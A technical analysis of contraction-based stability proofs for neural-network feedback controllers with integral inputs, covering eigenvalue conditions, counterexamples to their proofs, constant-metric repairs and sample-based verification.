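Song and colleagues then split F into F₁ + F₂. F₁ is F with dT_y/dt set to zero. F₂ is the remainder, [[R, 0], [PR, 0]], where R = (dT_y/dt) T_y⁻¹. F₂ is zero when T_y is constant.

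### The theorem and its proof

Let ν⁺ be an upper bound on the eigenvalues of F₂ + F₂ᵀ. The theorem in Appendix B of the paper states that the loop is incrementally exponentially stable in a region if some positive β satisfies

F₁ + F₁ᵀ ≺ −(β + max(ν⁺, 0)) I

at every time and every y in the region. It also requires T_yᵀT_y and (T_a⁻¹)ᵀT_a⁻¹ to be uniformly positive definite, which means that their eigenvalues stay above some positive constant.

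The proof follows the one for a general metric, with |δz|² + |δa|² as the squared length, so it requires every eigenvalue of the symmetric part of F to be at most −β. The largest eigenvalue of a sum of symmetric matrices is at most the sum of their largest eigenvalues, so this condition holds if F₁ is sufficiently negative relative to F₂. This bounds distances in (z, a).

The condition on T_y converts this bound from z to y, as the lower bound m₁ does for a general metric. The proof uses the condition on T_a only to show that |δa|² is not negative, which is always true. That condition also puts an upper limit on T_a, which is useful for bounding gaps in the command u.

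The theorem bounds F₁ + F₁ᵀ, but the proof bounds half of that sum, so the stated condition guarantees a rate of only β/2. The theorem also states the condition only over y, but P and Q depend on w as well, so the inequality has to hold over a region of pairs (y, w) that contains the trajectories and the path between them.

Splitting F can make the stability test stricter than necessary, so there is no reason to split it if dT_y/dt is known. Suppose the plant is dy/dt = −2y + u, the policy has slopes p = −1 to y and q = −1 to the integral, and T_y equals 1 and is growing at relative rate g. The largest eigenvalue of F₂ + F₂ᵀ is then 2.41g, and the theorem applies only up to g = 0.32. Testing F directly works for any positive g below 2.

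### One controller in two sets of coordinates

For the same plant, if the constant layers are identities and p = −1, the matrix is F = [[−2, 1], [2 + q, −1]].

For q = −1 this is [[−2, 1], [1, −1]], which is symmetric and has eigenvalues −0.38 and −2.62, so the loop passes with a rate of 0.38. The β in the theorem is twice the rate, so mistaking it for the rate would give 0.76.

For q = −20 the matrix is [[−2, 1], [−18, −1]]. Its symmetric part has an eigenvalue of +7.0, so the test fails. The loop is still stable, and its displacements oscillate and decay like exp(−1.5t).

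Now set T_a = √18 and divide the network's output by √18, so that the physical controller is still u = −y − 20w. The network's slopes become −0.24 and −4.71, and

F = [[−2, √18], [−√18, −1]].

The off-diagonal entries cancel in the symmetric part, leaving −2 and −1 on the diagonal. The same controller on the same plant now passes the check with a rate of 1. Keeping the old network behind the new layer would have given a different controller, with gains more than four times as large.

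For T_a = t, the test passes when the physical slope q lies between −(t + √2)² and −(t − √2)². With identity layers (t = 1), this range is −5.83 to −0.17, and with t = √18 it is −32 to −8. No constant T_a passes the test for both q = −1 and q = −20, although the loop is stable for every fixed negative q.

Scalar layers cannot certify a rate above 1 here, because rescaling leaves the diagonal of F unchanged. The upper left block is a more serious limit. Setting δa = 0 in the inequality shows that T_y(∂f/∂y)T_y⁻¹ must have a negative definite symmetric part, so the plant must already contract when the command is held fixed. The theorem therefore cannot certify a policy that stabilises an unstable plant such as dy/dt = y + u, whatever constant layers the designer chooses. Song and colleagues suggest running an existing controller underneath the network to stabilise the plant first.

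### Removing the integral

Both versions of the paper state that the results hold without the integral input, but no choice of layers can pass the Appendix B test in that case. Without the integral, Q = 0 and F = [[A, B], [PA, PB]]. The second block row is P times the first, so F is singular and some nonzero vector v satisfies Fv = 0. Then vᵀ(F + Fᵀ)v = 0, which contradicts the strict inequality.

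For example, the policy u = −y turns the plant dy/dt = −2y + u into dy/dt = −3y, which contracts at rate 3. But the test fails, because the symmetric part of F = [[−2, 1], [2, −1]] has an eigenvalue of +0.08. The policy forces δa = −δy, and F shrinks every such displacement at rate 3. The inequality, however, must also hold for displacements that never occur, such as (1, 2), which F sends to zero.

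When there is no integral, the remedy is to drop the coordinate a and test A + BP, the matrix that then governs δz. According to the conference version, the theorems can be derived similarly by removing the related terms. This is true if the derivation starts again from A + BP, but setting Q = 0 in F does not work.

### The dropped terms

Differentiating δa = P δz + Q δw exactly gives two more terms, (dP/dt)δz and (dQ/dt)δw, which for the scalar plant are (dp/dt)δz and (dq/dt)δw. Song and colleagues say that the small change in the network's input gradient can be ignored. But the extra terms are proportional to the displacement, just like the terms that Song and colleagues keep, so they do not become negligible when trajectories are close together. They are small only if the policy is nearly linear or its inputs change slowly, as they do near an equilibrium.

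If the plant is linear, the layers are constant and B is invertible, the test is still valid, for a reason that the paper does not give. Define η = B⁻¹(δz − A δw). Then

d(δw)/dt = δz = A δw + B η,

dη/dt = δa = P δz + Q δw = (PA + Q) δw + PB η.

The pair (δw, η) therefore obeys the equation with matrix F exactly, no matter how P and Q vary. A uniform bound on the symmetric part of F is then a contraction inequality with a constant metric on (y, w).

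This argument fails if the plant's Jacobian also varies, and then a loop can diverge while F passes at every moment. Suppose an outside signal switches both the plant and the policy between two settings, with identity layers throughout:

| Setting | Plant | p | q | F | Largest eigenvalue of symmetric part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dy/dt = −10y + u | −10 | −100 | [[−10, 1], [0, −10]] | −9.5 |
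| 2 | dy/dt = −0.1y + u | −0.1 | −1.01 | [[−0.1, 1], [−1, −0.1]] | −0.1 |

If the gap starts at δy = 0 and δw = 1, holding setting 1 for 0.1 time units and then setting 2 for 1.67 changes it to δy = 0 and δw = −3.1. Repeating this cycle roughly triples the size of the gap every 1.77 time units.

The growth comes from the switches. The first switch changes δa from −1.01 to −100 at once, and nothing in F represents this jump. A fast but smooth transition would have nearly the same effect. In the theorem, the slopes change because the state moves, not because a signal switches them, but the proof does not use that difference.

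### Layers that depend on the state

Song and colleagues recompute T_y and T_a at every time step from the plant's current Jacobian. For a nonlinear plant the layers then generally depend on the state, and two neighbouring trajectories have slightly different layers. The displacement of z = T_y(y)y becomes

δz = T_y δy + (δT_y) y,

and the second term is missing from F. A state-dependent T_a adds a similar term to δu.

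The missing term can be large enough to reverse the sign of δz. For a scalar state, T_y = 1/(1 + y²) is positive everywhere, but z = y/(1 + y²) rises only until y = 1 and then falls. The states y = 0.5 and y = 2 both give z = 0.4, so the network receives the same input from both. Layers that change only with time, in the same way for every trajectory, avoid the problem.

A metric that varies with state does not have this difficulty. Harapanahalli and colleagues use a state-dependent factor Θ(x), but they apply it only to displacements and never feed Θ(x)x to the network. Their test includes the derivative of Θ along the motion, so no term is missing.

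For the theorem about chains of subsystems, Song and colleagues treat a changing T_y as a temporary disturbance. They assume that T_y stops changing after some time N and that the distance between trajectories stays below a constant C_N until then. Their bound on the distance is C_N·exp(βN)·exp(−βt). This shows that trajectories converge, but it does not establish incremental exponential stability, because C_N does not shrink with the initial distance.

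### A single overshoot for all pairs

In the proof, C is an integral along the path between two initial states, so each pair has its own value instead of the single C that the definition requires. A uniform C needs upper bounds as well as the lower bound on T_y. At time zero both integrals are zero, so δa = P δz. If |P| never exceeds p₁ and the singular values of T_y (the factors by which it stretches vectors) stay between s₁ and s₂, then

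C = √(1 + p₁²) · s₂/s₁

works for every pair that starts at time zero. A policy with a term −z³ has no such p₁ on the whole space, though it has one on any bounded region. Song and colleagues list bounds on T_y, T_a and ∂π/∂z among the conditions of their separate result on disturbances, but not in the stability theorem.

A bound on y alone also depends on resetting the integrals at time zero. Two copies of the loop that have been running for a while can have the same y but different values of w. With p = −1 and q = −20, a difference of 1 in w then produces a gap of 2.9 in y within 0.3 time units. Because the gap in y started at zero, no finite C gives a bound that holds from every starting time. Such a guarantee must measure distance in y and w together.

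### The exact Jacobian in (y, w)

The state of the loop is the pair (y, w), so the contraction inequality can use its Jacobian directly. With constant layers, it is

J = [[∂f/∂y + (∂f/∂u) T_a P T_y, (∂f/∂u) T_a Q], [T_y, 0]].

If the layers depend on the state, automatic differentiation of the whole right-hand side supplies the extra terms. J does not involve the time derivative of P or Q, because the equation for displacements does not differentiate these matrices in time. The plant need not be stable by itself, and y and u may have different dimensions.

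For the scalar plant with identity layers and q = −20, J = [[−3, −20], [1, 0]]. This system is the unit mass of the previous section, with position w and speed y. The identity metric fails again, and the metric that worked in that section also fails because a position slope of −20 is outside the range it allows.

A constant metric is easy to find for this J. Tsukamoto shows that any M satisfying Lyapunov's inequality, MJ + JᵀM ⪯ −εI, gives a rate of ε divided by twice the largest eigenvalue of M. Solving MJ + JᵀM = −I means solving three linear equations for the three distinct entries of M. The solution is M = [[0.175, 0.025], [0.025, 3.575]], and the rate is only 0.14.

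The loop's true decay rate suggests a better right-hand side. The eigenvalues of J are −1.5 ± 4.21i, so the fastest possible rate is 1.5. Requiring MJ + JᵀM = −3M, and scaling M so that its first entry is 1, gives M = [[1, 1.5], [1.5, 20]]. Multiplying out confirms it:

MJ + JᵀM = [[−3, −4.5], [−4.5, −60]] = −3M.

The table compares these metrics with the one that T_a = √18 implies through the pair (δw, η). All three overshoots refer to the distance in (y, w).

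| Origin of the metric | M | Rate β | Overshoot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov equation with −I | [[0.175, 0.025], [0.025, 3.575]] | 0.14 | 4.5 |
| Layer T_a = √18 | [[1, 2], [2, 22]] | 1 | 5.2 |
| MJ + JᵀM = −3M | [[1, 1.5], [1.5, 20]] | 1.5 | 4.8 |

A real network's slopes vary, and the exact form handles this without extra terms. For a constant M, the set of allowed slopes is convex, so a metric that passes at two values of q also passes at every value between them. The metric [[1, 1.5], [1.5, 20]] passes at q = −25 and q = −15 with a rate of 0.9, so it certifies that rate for any policy with p = −1 whose integral slope stays in that range, however it varies.

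A constant metric can cover only a limited range of slopes. With p = −1, a constant metric exists for all slopes from −k₂ to −k₁ exactly when √k₂ − √k₁ is less than 3. The range from −16 to −2 meets this condition, but −20 to −1 does not. A policy with the wider range might still be contracting, but proving it would require a varying metric. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025), which tests the exact closed loop with a learned metric, notes that a constant metric is sometimes enough.

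Checking every combination of extreme slopes is impractical for a network with many neurons, since the number of combinations doubles with each neuron. *Contracting Neural Networks* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a single matrix inequality that covers every combination at once. It applies to systems of the form dx/dt = Ax + BΨ(Cx), where Ψ acts on each component separately and its slopes stay between fixed limits. A linear plant with a one-hidden-layer policy has this form, with x = (y, w). The inequality is sufficient but not always necessary, so failing it does not prove that the loop diverges.

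Common activation functions such as tanh have slopes between 0 and 1. Gokhale and colleagues show that, for the recurrent networks they study, using a lower slope limit of 0 instead of −1 admits strictly more weight matrices. But a slope of 0 is too low for the integral input. When w is large enough to saturate the tanh units, Q approaches zero, J becomes nearly singular, and no constant metric gives a positive rate. A policy of this kind can therefore pass only on a region that keeps w bounded.

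## What eigenvalue conditions prove and where they fail

The phrase "eigenvalue condition" covers three different calculations on the closed-loop Jacobian J, and a loop can pass one of them and fail another:

- The spectral test requires every eigenvalue of J to have a real part below some fixed negative number.
- The symmetric-part test requires every eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2 to be at most −β.
- The metric test is the full contraction inequality, dM/dt + MJ + JᵀM ⪯ −2βM.

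The symmetric-part test is the metric test with M = I, and both prove incremental exponential stability on a suitable region. The spectral test proves it only when J is constant. But Song and colleagues use a spectral test as the last step in proving their second theorem, which covers controllers arranged as a chain of small subsystems. A simple loop can meet all their constraints and still have neighbouring trajectories that separate exponentially.

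### How the tests relate

If J is constant, displacements decay exponentially if and only if every eigenvalue of J has a negative real part. Solving Lyapunov's equation then gives a metric in which displacements always shrink, but the symmetric-part test can still fail. For the cart on its stiff spring, both eigenvalues of J are −10, but the test fails because the symmetric part has an eigenvalue of +40.5.

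Any system that passes the symmetric-part test also passes the spectral test. If v is a unit eigenvector of J, the real part of its eigenvalue is v*(J + Jᵀ)v/2, where v* is the conjugate transpose of v, and this value cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part. Passing the metric test with a constant M also implies passing the spectral test, because F = ΘJΘ⁻¹ has the same eigenvalues as J. This implication can fail when M varies. For example, the pendulum in thick oil contracts even where J = −cos θ is positive.

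When J changes with time, let μ(t) be the largest eigenvalue of its symmetric part. A displacement can then grow by a factor of at most exp(∫μ dt), so μ may be positive for a while if it is negative enough at other times. *A note on uniform exponential stability of linear periodic time-varying systems* (Vrabel, 2019) shows that a linear system with a periodic matrix is exponentially stable if μ has a negative average over one period. In one of its examples, μ ranges from −13 to 2 and averages −3.45. The negative-average condition is the contraction inequality with the metric M = m(t)I, where m falls while μ is above its average and rises while μ is below it.

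### Constant negative eigenvalues, growing solutions

The standard counterexample to the spectral test is due to Vinograd. Josić and Rosenbaum, in *Unstable Solutions of Non-Autonomous Linear Differential Equations*, explain it geometrically. Start with the constant matrix

A₀ = [[−10, 12], [0, −1]],

whose eigenvalues are −10 and −1, and turn its whole pattern of motion clockwise at 6 radians per unit time. The resulting matrix is A(t) = R(t)A₀R(t)⁻¹, where R(t) is the rotation. Its eigenvalues are −10 and −1 at every instant, but dx/dt = A(t)x has a solution that grows like exp(2t).

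In coordinates that turn with the pattern, z = R(t)⁻¹x, the system has constant coefficients:

dz/dt = [[−10, 6], [6, −1]] z.

This matrix is the symmetric part of A₀ and has eigenvalues 2 and −13, so the solution grows as fast as the bound exp(∫μ dt) allows. The frozen system dx/dt = A₀x stretches some vectors briefly before shrinking them. The rotation keeps the solution pointing in the direction of greatest stretching, so it never starts to shrink.

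Josić and Rosenbaum prove that rotating a stable two-state matrix at some speed makes the system unstable exactly when the matrix's symmetric part has a positive eigenvalue, and they give the range of destabilising speeds. For A₀, these are clockwise speeds between 0.90 and 11.1, and the system remains stable under slower or faster rotation.

The spectral test can also reject a stable system. Josić and Rosenbaum describe an example by Wu that has eigenvalues 2 and −13 at every instant, although all its solutions decay with rates 1 and 10. The symmetric-part test rejects this system too, and only a varying metric can certify it.

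Instability can also occur without smooth rotation. *Instability in linear cooperative systems of ordinary differential equations* (Mierczyński, 2014) gives an example that alternates between two constant matrices, each with real eigenvalues, the larger being −1/2. The corresponding eigenvectors lie near different coordinate axes, and one solution grows without limit.

All these systems depend explicitly on time. In an autonomous loop J varies only because the state moves, and in 1960 Markus and Yamabe conjectured that the spectral test is then enough: if J passes at every state, every trajectory converges to the equilibrium. The conjecture holds for two states and fails for more. *Some open problems in low dimensional dynamical systems* (2020) mentions a counterexample in which every eigenvalue is −1 at every point. One such system is

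dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₃s², dx₂/dt = −x₂ − s², dx₃/dt = −x₃, with s = x₁ + x₂x₃.

Substitution confirms that the trajectory from (18, −12, 1) is (18eᵗ, −12e²ᵗ, e⁻ᵗ), which runs off to infinity.

### When slow variation is enough

The spectral test becomes valid again if J changes slowly enough. *Control in finite and infinite dimension* (2023) traces the instability to a single term. Write A(t) = S(t)D(t)S(t)⁻¹, with the eigenvalues in the diagonal matrix D and the eigenvectors in the columns of S. In the coordinates z = S⁻¹x,

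dz/dt = (D − S⁻¹ dS/dt) z.

The spectral test uses only D. The other term comes from the motion of the eigenvectors and is harmless if it is small compared with D.

Liu (2021), in *Unified stability criteria for perturbed LTV systems with unstable instantaneous dynamics*, constructs a contraction metric for slowly varying systems. At each instant, Liu holds A(t) fixed and solves the Lyapunov equation MA + AᵀM = −I for M(t). The left side of the contraction inequality is then dM/dt − I, which is negative definite as long as the norm of dM/dt stays below 1. Liu bounds that norm by 2c²|dA/dt|, where c is an upper bound on the eigenvalues of M, so M(t) is a valid contraction metric if A(t) changes slowly enough.

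Hill and Ilchmann (2009), in *Exponential stability of time-varying linear systems*, give a condition that needs no Lyapunov equation. Suppose that every frozen system satisfies |exp(A(t)s)| ≤ K·exp(−as) for s ≥ 0, and that A changes by at most L per unit time. The time-varying system is exponentially stable if K·L·ln(min{2, K}) < a². Vrabel quotes an older type of bound, which for two states requires |dA/dt| to stay below a⁶/(3N⁴), where N bounds the norm of A and the real parts of its eigenvalues stay below −a. (Another condition in the same theorem requires a > 4N, which is impossible as printed, because no eigenvalue can exceed the norm.)

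We can compare these conditions by rotating Vinograd's matrix at different speeds. At θ radians per unit time, L = 15θ. The other constants are K = 5/3, a = 1, N = 15.6 and c = 1.16.

| Condition | Certifies clockwise speeds up to |
|---|---|
| Bound quoted by Vrabel | 0.0000004 |
| Liu's bound on dM/dt | 0.025 |
| Hill and Ilchmann | 0.078 |
| Frozen Lyapunov metric with its exact derivative | 0.90 |
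| True limit for slow rotation | 0.90 |

The frozen metric itself adds almost no conservatism here. The other conditions are stricter because they replace matrices with their norms. An engineer who can compute dM/dt should substitute it directly into the contraction inequality rather than use a general slow-variation bound.

The assumption of slow variation suits learned controllers poorly. The Jacobian changes as fast as the state moves through regions where the network's slopes differ, so the condition in effect limits how fast the state can move, and a fast reference path can violate it. ReLU units are piecewise linear, so the Jacobian of a network that uses them also jumps. Liu allows jumps, and even periods when the spectral test fails, by limiting the total variation of A(t) over time instead of its derivative.

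### Layers from eigenvectors and a QR decomposition

Song and colleagues use eigenvalues because they lead to very simple constraints on the network. In their second theorem, they keep the layered controller u = T_a π(z, w), where z = T_y y and w is the integral of z. They choose the layers so that the matrix F splits into 2×2 blocks.

The input layer T_y diagonalises the plant's Jacobian, so A = T_y(∂f/∂y)T_y⁻¹ is a diagonal matrix of the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ. The paper calls T_y the eigenvector matrix, but in this formula it must be the inverse of the matrix whose columns are the eigenvectors. The theorem requires only that ∂f/∂y be diagonalisable, though a network with real inputs also needs the eigenvalues to be real. A plant with an oscillating mode has complex eigenvalues, which would make T_y y complex.

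The output layer T_a makes B = T_y(∂f/∂u)T_a upper triangular. Let E be the matrix with ones on the diagonal from top right to bottom left and zeros elsewhere. A QR decomposition factors a matrix into an orthogonal matrix and an upper triangular one. Applied here, it gives

(T_y ∂f/∂u)ᵀE = Q₀R₀, and then T_a = Q₀E and B = E R₀ᵀ E.

Multiplying by E on both sides turns the lower triangular R₀ᵀ into an upper triangular matrix. The paper's appendix uses this version. The main text gives a different product to factor, and factoring that product does not make B triangular in general.

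For example, suppose that ∂f/∂y = diag(−1, −2), so that T_y = I, and that the first command pushes both states while the second pushes only y₂. Then ∂f/∂u = [[1, 0], [1, 1]], and the construction gives

T_a = [[0.71, 0.71], [−0.71, 0.71]], B = [[0.71, 0.71], [0, 1.41]].

The auxiliary command a₁ now moves the two physical commands in opposite directions, and its effects on y₂ cancel. Only a₂ reaches y₂.

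A QR decomposition is unique only up to the signs of the columns of Q₀. If a numerical routine flips a sign between time steps, the same network output pushes the plant the opposite way. Since Song and colleagues recompute the layers at every step, an implementation has to keep the signs consistent, for instance by requiring the diagonal of R₀ to be positive.

The last ingredient is a separate network for each dimension, aᵢ = πᵢ(zᵢ, wᵢ), with slopes pᵢ = ∂πᵢ/∂zᵢ and qᵢ = ∂πᵢ/∂wᵢ. This makes both parts of the policy's Jacobian diagonal. Grouping δzᵢ with δaᵢ then makes F block upper triangular, with

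Fᵢᵢ = [[λᵢ, bᵢ], [pᵢλᵢ + qᵢ, pᵢbᵢ]] on the diagonal and Fᵢⱼ = [[0, Bᵢⱼ], [0, pᵢBᵢⱼ]] for j > i,

where bᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of B. The last subsystem depends only on itself, and each earlier one depends on itself and on those after it. The theorem states that the loop contracts in a region if some positive α satisfies

pᵢbᵢ + λᵢ < −α and qᵢbᵢ < −α

for every i, throughout the region and at all times. Each constraint is linear in one slope. If the plant is already stable, so that every λᵢ is negative, Song and colleagues reduce the constraints to pᵢbᵢ < 0 and qᵢbᵢ < 0, which concern only the signs of the slopes.

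The construction assumes that T_y eventually stops changing, so it ignores the term (dT_y/dt)T_y⁻¹. This is the moving-eigenvector term that destabilises Vinograd's system. For robot arms, Song and colleagues avoid the problem by using an underlying controller that makes ∂f/∂y and ∂f/∂u constant and diagonal. Both layers are then identities, the couplings between subsystems vanish, and the proof depends only on the two-by-two blocks.

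They also describe a different arrangement, in which two subsystems affect each other through couplings that are negative transposes of one another and so cancel in the symmetric part. They give no formula for layers that achieve this. They argue that suitable layers should exist by comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns, which is suggestive but not a proof.

### Why a triangular chain contracts

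If every diagonal block contracts and the couplings are bounded, a triangular chain contracts as a whole. Take two blocks with rate β and let r₁ and r₂ be the lengths of their displacements, each measured in its own metric. The second block receives nothing from the first, so r₂ decays at least as fast as exp(−βt). The first block contracts but also receives a push from the second:

dr₁/dt ≤ −βr₁ + κr₂,

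where κ bounds the coupling. Solving this gives r₁(t) ≤ exp(−βt)(r₁(0) + κt·r₂(0)). The factor t delays the decay but cannot prevent it.

Weighting the blocks differently gives a single metric for the chain. Scaling the first block's displacement by ε relative to the second's reduces the coupling to εκ, so the combined rate is at least β − εκ/2. When κ is larger than β, choosing ε = β/κ gives a rate of β/2 and multiplies the overshoot by at most κ/β. Longer chains work the same way, with another power of ε for each additional block.

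The couplings must be bounded. *A Treatise on Stability of Autonomous and Non-autonomous Systems* (2013) gives the example dx₁/dt = −x₁ + e²ᵗx₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂. Both eigenvalues are −1 at all times, but x₂ decays like e⁻ᵗ, so the coupling term e²ᵗx₂ grows like eᵗ and makes x₁ grow too. The couplings in the layered controller contain the slopes pᵢ. The theorem's constraints bound these slopes on one side only, so the other bound has to come from elsewhere, such as a bounded region of inputs.

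Even bounded couplings can produce a large overshoot in a long chain. In a chain of seven subsystems, let the first six obey dδᵢ/dt = −δᵢ + 5δᵢ₊₁ and the last obey dδ₇/dt = −δ₇. An initial gap of 1 in the last subsystem produces a gap of about 2,500 in the first after 6 time units, before all the gaps decay to zero.

### The last step of the proof

It remains to show that each block contracts. Song and colleagues write down the characteristic equation of Fᵢᵢ,

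s² − (λᵢ + pᵢbᵢ)s − qᵢbᵢ = 0,

and state that under the two constraints its roots are real and negative. They conclude that displacements are sums of decaying exponentials and that the block contracts.

With dᵢ = −(λᵢ + pᵢbᵢ) and kᵢ = −qᵢbᵢ, the equation becomes s² + dᵢs + kᵢ = 0. This is the characteristic equation of a mass on a spring with damping dᵢ and stiffness kᵢ, and the constraints require both to exceed α. Positive damping and stiffness put both roots in the left half-plane but do not make them real. For example, d = 3 and k = 3 give the roots −1.5 ± 0.87i. This slip is harmless for constant slopes, because a damped oscillation also decays exponentially and a constant metric certifies it.

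The more serious problem is that a network's slopes change as its inputs change. A sum of exponentials solves the displacement equation only when the coefficients are constant. When they vary, the argument only checks the eigenvalues at each instant, and Vinograd's system shows that such a check does not prove stability by itself. In *On the Stability of Linear Time-Varying Differential Equations*, Zaitsev and Kim (2022) show that for single equations of this kind with varying coefficients, having all roots in the left half-plane at each instant is neither necessary nor sufficient for stability. Kharitonov's theorem reduces the stability check to four polynomials when the coefficients are constants that lie in given intervals. Zaitsev and Kim also prove that the analogous theorem for varying coefficients fails.

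### A loop that meets the constraints and diverges

The following worked example has one state, one command and identity layers:

dy/dt = −0.05y + u + g(t), dw/dt = y, u = −0.05y − w − w²/4.

Here λ = −0.05, b = 1, and the policy's slopes are p = −0.05 and q = −(1 + w/2). On the region |w| ≤ 1.5, pb + λ is −0.1 and qb is at most −0.25, so both constraints hold with α = 0.05. The theorem's other conditions also hold because T_y is constant and there is only one block.

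The outside signal g(t) could be a disturbance or the effect of a moving reference. Choose

g(t) = −3 cos 2t − 0.2 sin 2t + (cos² 2t)/4.

Substitution shows that w = cos 2t, y = −2 sin 2t is then a solution, and it never leaves the region. Displacements from it obey

d²(δw)/dt² + 0.1 d(δw)/dt + (1 + 0.5 cos 2t) δw = 0.

This is a damped Mathieu equation, which describes a spring whose stiffness rises and falls periodically. Here the stiffness varies at twice the spring's natural frequency, the most effective rate for adding energy to the oscillation.

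To estimate the growth, try δw = r(t)(cos t − sin t) with r changing slowly. Keeping only the terms that oscillate at frequency 1 gives

dr/dt = (0.5/4 − 0.1/2) r = 0.075r.

Including the next harmonic changes the growth rate only slightly, to 0.074, so the gap between neighbouring trajectories doubles about every 9 time units. This happens even though both roots of the block are in the left half-plane at every instant, with real part −0.05. In the growing solution, the spring is stiff while the gap is closing and soft while it is opening, so it returns more energy than it absorbs, and the damping is too weak to remove the surplus.

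No metric can make the claim true, because a bounded metric that satisfied the contraction inequality on |w| ≤ 1.5 would force displacements along this solution to decay, and they do not. The symmetric-part test correctly rejects the loop because the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of F is about −0.05 + |w|/4, which is positive when |w| exceeds 0.2.

Song and colleagues write the plant in this theorem without explicit dependence on time t, but the outside signal g still matters. With g = 0, trajectories that start near rest spiral in to the equilibrium, and the converse theorem of Giesl and colleagues gives a state-dependent metric on a bounded region around it. The slope constraints are the same with or without g, because g does not appear in J. The conditions on a state-dependent metric can differ between the two cases, because dM/dt depends on how the state moves, so a proof based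 on such a metric has to account for the signals that drive the loop.

### A constant metric for varying stiffness

A constant M removes the dependence on how the state moves, because dM/dt is zero. In the coordinates (y, w), the exact Jacobian of a single block with identity layers is J = [[−d, −k], [1, 0]]. Suppose that the damping d is fixed and the stiffness k varies between positive limits k₁ and k₂. A single constant metric works for the whole range exactly when

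d > √k₂ − √k₁.

The previous section used this condition with d = 3. It is a case of the circle criterion, a classical stability test for feedback whose gain varies between two limits. Here a direct proof is short. Try M = [[1, d/2], [d/2, h + d²/2]], where h is a number still to be chosen. Multiplying out gives

MJ + JᵀM = [[−d, h − k], [h − k, −dk]].

This matrix is negative definite exactly when |h − k| < d√k. As before, a constant metric that passes at k₁ and k₂ also passes in between, so a suitable h exists exactly when k₂ − d√k₂ < k₁ + d√k₁. Rearranging gives k₂ − k₁ < d(√k₂ + √k₁), and dividing by √k₂ + √k₁ gives the condition √k₂ − √k₁ < d. Any such h also makes M positive definite. Replacing the entry d/2 with another number m narrows the allowed range, because it replaces d with 2√(m(d − m)), which is smaller than d.

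In the Mathieu example, k ranges from 0.25 to 1.75 on the region |w| ≤ 1.5. The damping must therefore exceed 0.82, but the loop's damping is only 0.1. At that damping, a stiffness that starts at 1 could rise only to 1.21 before the constant metric failed.

Changing the policy to u = −0.95y − w − w²/4 raises the damping to 1. With h = 0.5, the metric M = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]] certifies a rate of 0.067 with an overshoot of 1.73, however w moves within the region. The inequality no longer depends on the outside signal, although the signal still affects whether trajectories stay in the region.

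The condition is stricter than necessary for any particular signal. Along w = cos 2t the stiffness varies between 0.5 and 1.5, and the damping thresholds are as follows:

| Claim about stiffness between 0.5 and 1.5 | Damping must exceed |
|---|---|
| Displacements decay when k = 1 + 0.5 cos 2t | 0.25 |
| Displacements decay however k varies | 0.33 |
| A constant metric proves it | 0.52 |

The middle value comes from the worst-case switching, where k is 1.5 while the gap closes and 0.5 while it opens. For damping between 0.33 and 0.52, the loop is safe for any variation in k, but proving this requires a varying metric.

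Requiring real roots, as the original proof was meant to do, is enough when the damping is constant and k stays above some positive k₁. Real roots mean k ≤ d²/4, so √k₂ is at most d/2 and the condition for a constant metric holds. Real roots are not enough when the damping also varies. In the plant dy/dt = −y + u, for example, the slopes (p, q) can switch between (−1, −1), which gives a double root at −1, and (−39, −400), which gives a double root at −20. If the gap is initially in y alone, holding the first setting for 1 time unit, the second for 0.05 and the first again for 0.11 returns the gap to y alone, 2.2 times as large and with its sign reversed. Repeating the cycle makes the gap grow without limit.

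When both slopes vary, the contraction inequality for a chosen constant metric M is still linear in d and k. So if it holds with the same rate at the four corners of a rectangle of (d, k) values, it holds throughout the rectangle. Because all four corner checks use the same M, they remain valid however fast the slopes change, unlike checks of Kharitonov's polynomials.

The same repair applies to the full chain if the plant is linear and the layers are constant. In the exact coordinates (zᵢ, wᵢ), the diagonal blocks are [[−dᵢ, −kᵢ], [1, 0]] and the couplings are Bᵢⱼ[[pⱼ, qⱼ], [0, 0]] for j > i, so the system is still triangular. Each block needs its own constant metric that works for the full range of its damping and stiffness, and the slopes must be bounded in size to keep the couplings bounded. The argument for triangular chains then gives a metric for the whole loop. The sign conditions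 on the slopes no longer suffice, and the designer also has to limit how much the integral slope qᵢ varies. A block with less damping tolerates less variation.

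## Checking the condition from sampled points and with solvers

The contraction inequality has to hold at every state in a region, but a computer can evaluate it at only finitely many. Training programs usually penalise violations at sampled states and stop when the penalty reaches zero. A proof also has to cover the states in between. For small systems, a grid can do this if there is a known limit on how fast the gap between the two sides of the inequality changes. Satisfiability solvers and neural network verifiers search the region for violations instead.

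### Why zero training loss proves nothing

For a metric M and a target rate β, let C(x) = dM/dt + MJ + JᵀM + 2βM, and let h(x) be the largest eigenvalue of C(x). The inequality C(x) ⪯ 0 holds exactly when h(x) ≤ 0. A common training loss averages max(0, h(xᵢ) + ε) over the sampled states xᵢ, where ε is a small margin. Zero loss means h is at most −ε at the samples. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* notes that such training typically does not guarantee stability away from the data.

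Sampled points can miss a region where the condition fails. Suppose the policy u = 0.02 tanh(100x) controls the plant dx/dt = −x + u. The closed-loop Jacobian is positive only for |x| < 0.0088, where the policy's slope is above 1. A hundred random samples from −1 to 1 have a 41% chance of all missing that interval, in which case a penalty on positive Jacobians is zero. Yet the loop has two stable equilibria, near −0.019 and 0.019, so it is not incrementally exponentially stable.

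Sampling is more likely to miss a violation when the system has more state variables. Suppose the condition fails inside a cube one tenth as wide as the sampled region. The cube fills 1% of the region in two dimensions and a millionth of it in six. In six dimensions, 500 random samples would all miss the cube 99.95% of the time.

### Covering the gaps between grid points

Preciado closes the gaps with a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that h(x) and h(y) never differ by more than L|x − y|. Suppose that every state in the region lies within τ of some grid point, and that h is at most −Lτ at every grid point. Any state x then has a grid point xᵢ within τ, so

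h(x) ≤ h(xᵢ) + Lτ ≤ 0,

and the inequality holds throughout the region.

In the tanh example, the Jacobian changes by up to 154 per unit of x and is never below −1. The grid test applied to the Jacobian can therefore pass only if τ is at most 1/154, which puts neighbouring points at most 0.013 apart. The Jacobian is positive on an interval 0.0176 wide, so a grid that fine has a point inside it, and the test correctly fails.

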